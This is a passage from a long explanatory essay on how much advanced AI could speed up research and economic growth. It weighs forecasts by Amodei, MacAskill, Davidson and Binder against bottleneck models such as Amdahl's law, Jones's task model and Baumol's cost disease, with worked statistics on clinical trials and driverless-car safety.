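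Amodei has since moved towards his critics on how fast AI will improve. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI published in January 2026, he repeats his definition of powerful AI and thinks it may be only one or two years away. He now gives much more weight to AI improving AI, and thinks AI may be one or two years from building its successor without human help. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that could take control of existing robots and speed up the design of new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That seems right on biology, since getting powerful AI sooner would not make an experiment on mice any shorter.

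### A century of technology in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse side with the critics in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They think AI will probably match humanity's combined research ability within two decades, and that the ten years after that will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress, or far more.

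MacAskill and Moorhouse start with the size of the AI workforce. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. If the AI workforce matched the human one and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would be 625 times as large two years later. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year, which still multiplies the AI workforce by about ten million in a decade.

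More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. The easy ideas go first, so later ones take more work, and people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The paper captures both effects in a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. Doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only 68 percent, and growth slows as A rises. To make technology advance ten times as fast for ten years, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40 percent a year, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, research effort increases ten million-fold. By the paper's calculation, that would produce more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

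So far the equation includes only thinking as an input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse then add laboratories, equipment and physical labour, with a weight of 30 percent. Thinking gets the other 70 percent, which is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If these physical inputs did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 10,000-fold instead of 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, it still increases a thousand times more than that.

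The comfortable margin depends on the equation's assumption that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher case, in which AI researchers quickly use up the work they can do in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must run one after another. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to growth. If ideas never become harder to find, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, a 13-fold gain. Once ideas do become harder to find, they concede, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear. The dispute therefore depends much less on the number of AI researchers than on how much research has to be done in sequence.

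The paper gives other reasons to think that experiments will not hold progress back too much. If thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also re-examine existing data, and simulations could replace some physical tests. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories, staffed first by people and later by robots. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not estimate how many experiments better planning would save, which is the number that matters most in biology.

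The forecast is also about technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century of progress could happen in a decade even with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They expect medicine to speed up, but less than those fields. Their forecast could still be correct if patients waited almost as long for new drugs as they do now.

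### Robots that build robots

Even a very large AI workforce would still need laboratories, factories and physical labor. In the fastest forecasts, AI supplies these too. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers so well that physical output grows about tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and more factories, doubling their number about once a year with present technology. Finally, molecule-sized machines copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), keep the three stages and discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might run short.

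The speeding up relies on a familiar pattern in manufacturing. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made has doubled, the price has fallen by about 20 percent. If robots follow the same pattern, each generation will be cheaper than the last, and the next doubling will take less time. To support the fastest rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and digestion, and can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. This shows that physics allows complex machines to copy themselves quickly, but it is a poor guide to how quickly industry will do so, because flies eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would have to mine, refine and transport nearly all their materials.

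Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. A steel mill, for instance, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of the machinery need steel. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, adds the cost of building them, and calculates that the whole system could make a second copy of itself in about a year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time.

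That is much faster than any economy has ever grown, mainly because today's economy has little use for more factories than its workers can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly everything into growth. Binder finds that it would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. The calculation doesn't depend on new science, but it does depend on AI that can do any job a person can, which Binder considers far beyond current systems.

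Growth would be slower at the start. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, from the series of posts behind Binder's article, explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch immediately to maximum growth. Binder expects total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

| Forecast or measurement | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
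|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated factories | About 2.5 years | A factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of factories do so |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and automated factories | About a year, later days or weeks | AI does all the thinking, and robots the physical work |
| Binder | Physical output | About a year, or under two with construction delays | Full automation, with the production methods of 2017 |
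| Epoch AI | Robots made per year | About three years | None: this is the recent average across types of robot |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, which also finds that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. This ceiling should rise as suppliers expand, but Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation would require at least 20 times that ceiling. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months, to equal the human population by 2050.

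Such growth could help biology by supplying laboratories. If their number doubled every one to two years, there would be ten times as many after three to seven years, which would remove one of the weak points in Amodei's argument that many discoveries can proceed in parallel. It would do less to shorten each experiment. Binder argues that a few tasks that machines can't do would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That argument holds for tasks that more workers can finish sooner, but an experiment on ageing in mice takes as long as the mice take to grow old, and extra workers can only start more experiments.

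## How far slow tasks hold back fast ones

Suppose a research project lasts 12 years. Experiments that nobody can shorten take 8 of them, and reading, planning, analysis and writing take the other 4. If AI does those 4 years of work instantly, the project still takes 8 years, so it finishes only 1.5 times faster. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time becomes k times faster, then

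speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

In this project, p is one third. If AI works ten times faster than people instead of instantly, the project takes 8.4 years, so a tenfold speedup already provides most of the gain that instant work would.

People on both sides of the argument accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about how much of a real project belongs in the slow 8 years and whether AI can move work out of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow part to stay large, while Amodei expects researchers to find methods that shrink it. By the same law, faster experiments become more valuable once AI has done everything else. Halving the time spent on experiments in the original project would save 4 years out of 12, making it 1.5 times faster. When only the experiments remain, the same change saves 4 years out of 8, making the project twice as fast.

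### Finishing sooner and finishing more

Amdahl's law is about latency, the time one project takes. AI could also raise throughput, the number of projects that finish in a year, without shortening any of them. A company that starts one eight-year project a year has eight under way and finishes one a year. If it starts ten a year instead, it will eventually finish ten a year, but it will need laboratory space for 80 at once, and the first extra results will still take eight years to arrive.

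Running more projects at once can bring a success sooner if the projects do not depend on one another. Suppose each takes 8 years and has a one in ten chance of working. A company that tries them one after another needs ten attempts on average, or 80 years. If it runs ten side by side, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success after 8 years. This might work for ten unrelated ways of attacking a disease, but not for projects that rely heavily on the results of earlier ones.

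Forecasts of "ten times as much progress" often leave unclear whether they mean that each advance will arrive sooner (latency) or that more advances will arrive in a given period (throughput). Someone who is ill today needs a treatment soon, so a tenfold rise in the number of treatments arriving in the 2040s may not help them. Throughput may matter more to a health service planning 50 years ahead.

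### Research as a set of tasks

Amdahl's law is too simple for most research, because laboratories can move money and people from one task to another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a more general model to answer Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. Jones divides research into many tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. "Machines" include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes. Progress depends on

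- the share of tasks that machines do;
- how good the machines are at those tasks;
- a number called θ (theta), which measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest.

The rate of progress is a kind of average over all the tasks. If r is how much of a task gets done, the rate is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Each value of θ gives a different kind of average. In the table, two equally important tasks both start at 1, and only one improves.

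| θ | Kind of average | One task becomes 100 times better | One task becomes infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

Amdahl's law is the harmonic case, θ = −1, because the times of tasks done in sequence add up. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour and the other half instantly averages only 60 miles an hour. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," Jones said in a 2026 talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*.

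### What infinitely good machines would add

Jones then supposes that machines suddenly become λ (lambda) times better at the tasks they already do. The laboratory keeps the same budget and divides it in the best way. If s is the share of the budget that it spent on machines before the change, research becomes faster by a factor of

(1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones sets s at one third. With θ = −1, b is one half. As machines improve and λ grows without limit, λ^(−b) shrinks to zero and the speed-up in research approaches 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25 times.

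Most of that gain would come quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If all research machines improved at that rate, research would be 1.7 times faster after one year, 2.1 times after two and 2.2 times after three. Real laboratories would gain less, because cheaper AI does not improve a centrifuge or a building. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely good AI makes research just 1.44 times faster.

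Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With θ = −1, the upper limit on these gains is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI can't do. The next table applies Jones's formula to several cases, with weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) and stronger ones (θ = −3) for comparison.

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of today's spending on everything else | Speed-up, θ = −1/2 | Speed-up, θ = −1 | Speed-up, θ = −3 |
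|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 27 | 9 | 4.3 |
| All machine tasks and nine tenths of human tasks | 1/15 | 3,375 | 225 | 37 |

In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. Jones concludes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not speed up research tenfold in a field where more than half of the human work can't be done on a computer. In pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, the gain could be enormous.

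The speedups in the lower rows depend on telescopes and centrifuges, as well as AI, being infinitely good, which is an optimistic assumption about equipment. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, AI that takes over nine tenths of the human tasks makes research about 18 times faster, rather than 225 times.

The model also helps explain MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. Their main equation corresponds roughly to θ = 0. But with their 30 percent weight on physical inputs, Jones's rule allows an 11-fold speed-up even at θ = −1. Strong bottlenecks therefore don't rule out a tenfold gain, but that gain depends on whether AI can do everything laboratories now pay people to do, including bench work.

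Small speed-ups would matter too. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, roughly a 1.44-fold increase, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today instead of about 15 times. This assumes that the faster growth lasts. Jones also notes evidence that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If so, better AI would have a larger effect at first than later.

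### How far to trust the estimate

The value θ = −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who used citations to papers and patents to work out how the records of individual researchers combine in a team. If one researcher's work usually earns 100 citations and another's earns 10, the arithmetic average is 55 and the harmonic average is 18. In the typical field, the results of joint work were closer to the harmonic average. θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they studied.

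This is good evidence that a weak colleague holds a team back, but only indirect evidence about AI. The study compared people with other people, and researchers differ far less from each other than from a machine that works a million times faster. A strong scientist may also choose a less ambitious project when working with a weaker colleague, which would lower citations for a different reason. Jones accepts that the data are about people but thinks the same principles apply to machines.

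Jones also appeals to history. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have sped up enormously, though Jones admits that nobody has a good measure of how fast it advances. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, and AlphaFold has not transformed the pace of drug design. These examples are persuasive evidence that one very good tool is not enough to speed up a whole field. They are weaker evidence about AI that does many tasks at once.

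A more serious problem for biology is that the model accounts for spending but not waiting time. The 2.25-fold gain is the product of two 1.5-fold gains. The first comes from infinitely good machines removing a third of the work, as in Amdahl's law. The second comes from spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks, which helps only if money can speed them up. Hiring more people can speed up sample preparation, but not an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

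If money could speed up none of the remaining tasks, and time were split between tasks in the same way as money, the 2.25-fold gain would fall to 1.5, the 11-fold gain to 3.3 and the 225-fold gain to 15. In practice, the remaining tasks probably take a larger share of the time than of the money, because waiting is often cheap. Keeping a cage of mice for two years may cost less than a month of a scientist's salary but take up most of the project's time.

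On the other hand, the model may be too pessimistic, because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. Researchers can reorganise their work around the tasks that have become faster, as factory owners eventually reorganised their factories around electric motors. In 1988 John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, made a similar argument about computing. He replied to Amdahl's law that people who get a faster computer usually use it on bigger problems, so the part that can't be sped up becomes a smaller share of the work. If analysis were almost free, a biologist might measure 10,000 things in each mouse instead of ten. Each study would take just as long, but the biologist might need fewer of them.

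So θ = −1 is a reasonable starting point for the next few years, when most laboratories will still work much as they do now. It is a weak basis for predicting what they could do after ten or twenty years of reorganisation. The share of tasks that AI can do would also change in that time, and that share has a larger effect than θ in Jones's model.

### Software has slow stages too

If bottlenecks mattered only where experiments are slow, software should show few signs of them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tests this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It compares developers who started using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone on a whole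 task.

With all three generations combined, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). The gains were much smaller at the later stages of the work.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three generations, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
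| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

People still have to decide what to build, review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and judge whether it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily extra code can substitute for this work. Their result corresponds to θ of about −3, a stronger bottleneck than Jones assumes for research. By their estimate, even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 60 percent. They warn that their model is highly stylised, and they fitted it to the oldest tools, which affect only the writing of code.

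The pattern continued after release. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. But new apps received no more ratings in total in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover good ones.

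Some of the measures exaggerate the bottleneck. AI agents tend to write longer code than people do, so a 17-fold rise in lines of code overstates the increase in useful work. A company that publishes a new version every month may put more improvements into each version without publishing more often. The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

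The bottleneck is also moving. The earliest tools helped only with writing code. Later agents could prepare a whole set of changes for review, called a pull request, and they increased the number of pull requests more than the number of commits. The data on developers end in December 2025, so they don't cover the much stronger agents of 2026. Software developers can remove such bottlenecks quickly because a new tool for reviewing code is software too, and they can test it in minutes. A biologist may first have to build a better instrument or wait for a regulator.

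### From one field to the whole economy

Slow tasks have a similar effect on the economy as a whole. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Spending and workers move to industries that have improved less, and these increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

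An imaginary country has 100 workers, 50 on farms and 50 in restaurants, and its people always want food and restaurant meals in the same proportion. New machines make each farm worker ten times as productive. The country now needs only about 9 farm workers, and the other 91 can work in restaurants, so it produces 1.8 times as much of both. A second tenfold improvement on the farms adds only another 9 percent, because so few people still work there. However productive farms become, total output can't more than double unless restaurants improve too.

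Jones gives computers as a real example. He told the San Francisco Fed that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 10^17 in 50 years, while economy-wide productivity has only tripled. Both figures look too high. If computer performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 34 million in 50 years. US productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by about 0.8 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, which would be a factor of 1.5 over 50 years. The contrast is still striking with these lower figures.

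Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to AI in a 2019 book chapter. They argued that if an economy needs all of its tasks, automating some of them brings only a limited gain, and growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Benjamin Jones later combined this with his model of research and called the result a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back progress within each field of research, and slow fields hold back the economy, because the products of fast-moving fields become cheap and make up a smaller share of it. He thinks health works similarly, since people need all of their vital organs to work. A cure for heart disease adds less to lifespan than one might expect if cancer and dementia remain.

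Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how strong these effects have been in the United States. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

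Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one result in which AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and any explosion of growth becomes visible after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than the economists imagine. People who believe bottlenecks are strong can therefore still make very different forecasts. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that harm may come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one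 link in a chain.

### Whether research is where most of the value lies

This would matter less for the economy if most of AI's benefits came from ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that they will. They criticise Amodei and other AI leaders for expecting the largest benefits to come from research.

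They argue from the sources of past growth. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and about half of that came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. They estimate that private and public R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth. Better management, practice and the spread of known ideas explain much of the rest. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so AI that could do any job would earn far more outside research.

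They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

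The accounting probably understates how much research contributes to growth. Companies keep buying new equipment partly because researchers keep inventing better equipment, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to investment depends on R&D. Benjamin Jones points out that building more covered wagons would not have cut the trip from Illinois to California to five hours. The accounting also relies on past growth, when researchers were scarce, so it is a poor guide to what a hundred times as much research would contribute.

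Their claim that AI would transform ordinary work before research looks right so far for medical research, but it was wrong for mathematics. AI proved famous theorems in 2026, when most people's jobs had changed little. Mathematics is almost all abstract reasoning, while medical research still depends on the practical tasks in their list.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, slow experiments limit only a modest part of AI's effect on the economy. An AI system that handles insurance claims doesn't have to wait for experiments on mice. But a country could become much richer through automated office work and still wait a long time for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Broad automation would help medical research indirectly, by funding and building laboratories. Erdil and Barnett expect this indirect help to do more for science than AI that replaces researchers.

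### What productivity figures can show

US output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is only slightly above the 1988 to 2022 average of 1.9 percent a year, and well below the roughly 3 percent a year of the computer boom around 2000.

The 2026 figure for productivity growth may be somewhat too low. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that official statistics understate US economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the chipmaker Nvidia's US income. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Adding 0.3 points would bring productivity growth to about 2.4 percent. But the missing income comes from designing and selling chips, so it doesn't show that the people who use AI get more done.

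Productivity statistics are a particularly poor guide to what AI does for research. A proof of a famous theorem adds almost nothing to measured output. A drug that AI helps design this year adds to output only when companies sell it, which may be in the late 2030s. Statisticians also value much research by what it cost, so cheaper discoveries can lower the recorded amount of research.

Economists disagree about what to expect from generative AI, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe its effect on productivity as uncertain. Some inventions raise growth only while they are spreading. Others raise it for much longer because they lead to further inventions or make research more efficient. The economist Alex Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* why gains on single tasks take time to appear in national figures. A developer who writes code twice as fast still has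 to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. Tasks done without AI may even take longer if the organisation has not adapted.

A few years of ordinary productivity growth can't show how capable AI is, because very capable AI held back by strong bottlenecks would raise productivity about as much as mediocre AI with no bottlenecks. But if output per hour grew by 5 percent a year for several years, AI would almost certainly have taken over a large share of the slow tasks as well as the fast ones.

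## What limits the learning from experiments

Jones's model doesn't explain why experiments should stay slow once AI is far more intelligent than any scientist. One reason is that some questions take a lot of data to answer. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 percent of the time. By the usual standards of statistics, telling which takes about 20,000 flips, however intelligent the experimenter is. A more intelligent experimenter might think of a better experiment, such as measuring the coin's shape very precisely. How much time a better experiment saves varies a lot, because experiments are slow for different reasons.

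### Noise and the size of a study

Some patients recover without treatment, and others stay ill despite it. To find out whether a drug works, researchers usually give it to one group, give a dummy treatment to another and compare the average results. Chance alone can produce a difference, so the groups have to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. The number of subjects they need in each group is then about

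n = 16 ÷ d²

The 16 ÷ d² rule follows from the random error in the difference between the two groups' averages, which is typically √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations with n people in each group. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent and reach 80 percent power, the true effect, d, has to be about 2.8 times that error (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power). Solving d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) for n gives 15.7 ÷ d², which rounds to 16 ÷ d².

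| Effect size, d | Subjects per group | Subjects in all | Time to recruit them at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (weak) | 400 | 800 | 40 months |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64 | 128 | About 6 months |
| 0.8 (strong) | 25 | 50 | 2.5 months |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample size a study needs to detect it. This supports Amodei's claim that drugs with large effects could get through trials quickly, although someone has to find such drugs first.

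Better design can also reduce the number of patients a study needs. If researchers measure each patient before treatment, and that measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with the final one, they can remove the predictable part of the variation and need only about half as many patients. Choosing patients who are likely to respond can reduce the number much further. If a drug has an effect of 0.8 standard deviations in a quarter of patients and none in the rest, the average effect is 0.2, and a trial in all patients needs about 400 per group. If a blood test could identify the quarter who respond, 25 per group would be enough. AI might work out such a test from what biologists already know about the disease, but often researchers can only learn who responds by treating people.

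Researchers also learn more from each study when they test better ideas. If 10 out of 100 ideas are right, 100 studies with 80 percent power will confirm 8 of them and produce four or five false positives. If AI improved the ideas so that 50 out of 100 were right, 100 such studies would confirm 40 and produce two or three false positives. Researchers would confirm five times as many correct ideas, although each study would take just as long.

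### Events that almost never happen

Rare events need large samples for a different reason. Suppose a car has a small chance p of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after n miles with no fatal crash, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

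If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Other questions about deaths take much longer to answer.

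| What the test has to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate | 11 billion | About 500 years |
| The rate is 5 percent lower than the human rate | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

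The last two rows follow the same pattern as the drug trials. Detecting an improvement a quarter as large takes roughly 16 to 20 times as many miles.

When RAND published these figures, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It did this with a much larger fleet than RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. Miles are easy to collect in parallel because no car's trip depends on the result of another's.

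At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of RAND's minimum. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The death counts even though the Waymo did not cause the crash, because the human figure also includes deaths regardless of fault. That one death raises the minimum to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

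The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts about 3 crashes involving its cars that caused serious injury or death, and estimates that human drivers on the same streets would have had about 58. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 180 and 1,020. Waymo could show this without billions of miles because injuries are more common than deaths and the improvement is large. At the injury rate RAND used, detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 161 million miles, but detecting an 80 percent reduction would take only about 8 million.

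Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's many minor incidents a person would have reported, so the 68 percent is less certain than it looks. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, which could easily be chance.

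Neither analysis shows how the cars would do in snow, and Waymo's figures leave out freeways and combine many versions of the software. A new version might be worse than the last, and by the rule of three it would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is still safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they could cover that distance within weeks, but only by using the new version on public roads.

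Waymo has also tried to learn about fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen. It simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulating past crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only driverless cars would cause.

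### Experiments that have to wait for one another

It is much harder to save time by running tests side by side when each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose biologists need to make six genetic changes to get a cell to produce a new chemical. Each change has ten options, only one of which works, and nobody can tell whether a change has worked unless all the earlier ones are right.

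The biologists could find the right option for one change before moving on to the next, which takes six rounds of ten tests each. Or they could save time by testing every combination of options for two changes at once, which takes 100 tests a round but only three rounds. The table assumes that each round takes two months and each test costs $1,000.

| Rounds | Changes tested together | Tests | Time | Cost |
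|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 12 months | $60,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 100 = 300 | 6 months | $300,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 | 4 months | $2 million |
| 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 months | $1 billion |

The first halving of the time costs an extra $240,000, but going from four months to two costs almost a billion dollars more. All of the extra cost comes from serial dependence, because 60 tests in a single round would be enough if the six changes did not depend on one another. Noise would make testing a million combinations in one round even less attractive, because a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false successes.

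If an AI system can correctly rule out eight of the ten options for each of the six changes, only 2⁶ = 64 combinations remain. The biologists can then test them all in a single two-month round for $64,000, about the price of the slowest plan.

But the predictor has to be right about all six changes. If the two options it keeps for each change include the right one 90 percent of the time, the chance of that is 0.9^6, or 53 percent. Otherwise all 64 tests fail, and the biologists can't tell which prediction was wrong. They could then assume that the AI made just one mistake and test every combination that fits, which takes another 1,536 tests. After two rounds and 1,600 tests, they would have an 89 percent chance of success. Without a predictor, 2,000 tests in two rounds would have been certain to succeed. An AI system that was right 99 percent of the time would have a 94 percent chance of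 success in the first round.

The 90 percent predictor is more useful to biologists who are willing to work slowly, one change at a time. They test its top two candidates for each change and try the other eight only if both fail. On average this takes about 17 tests instead of 60, but it requires between six and seven rounds. A fairly good predictor therefore reduces the number of tests well before it is reliable enough to save time.

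Real searches are often easier than this one, since several routes may work and a partial success may show where to look next. But companies that use AI to design drugs still work in rounds. In *The closed-loop manifesto*, Jake Feala, who writes about AI and biotechnology, gives the example of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. He says an AI model proposed a batch of antibodies, the laboratory measured them, and the company retrained the model on the results and repeated the process several times. The antibody had to bind its target very tightly, last for months in the body and be easy to manufacture. Feala thinks no AI could have predicted the right sequence without those rounds. That may be true of the models Generate had, but one example can't show how many rounds a better model would need.

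### How well a laboratory test predicts patients

In the search above, a test that succeeds has found the right answer. Drug researchers can't assume this, because a compound that works in cells or mice may do nothing for patients. A test's predictive validity is how well its results predict the results in patients.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated how much this matters. In their decision model, each compound has one score for how well it does in the laboratory and another for how well it would do in patients, and both scores follow a bell curve. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two. At 1, both scores rank compounds in the same order, and at 0, the laboratory ranking is worthless. The company takes a compound forward if its laboratory score is above a threshold, and the compound succeeds if its patient score is above a second threshold.

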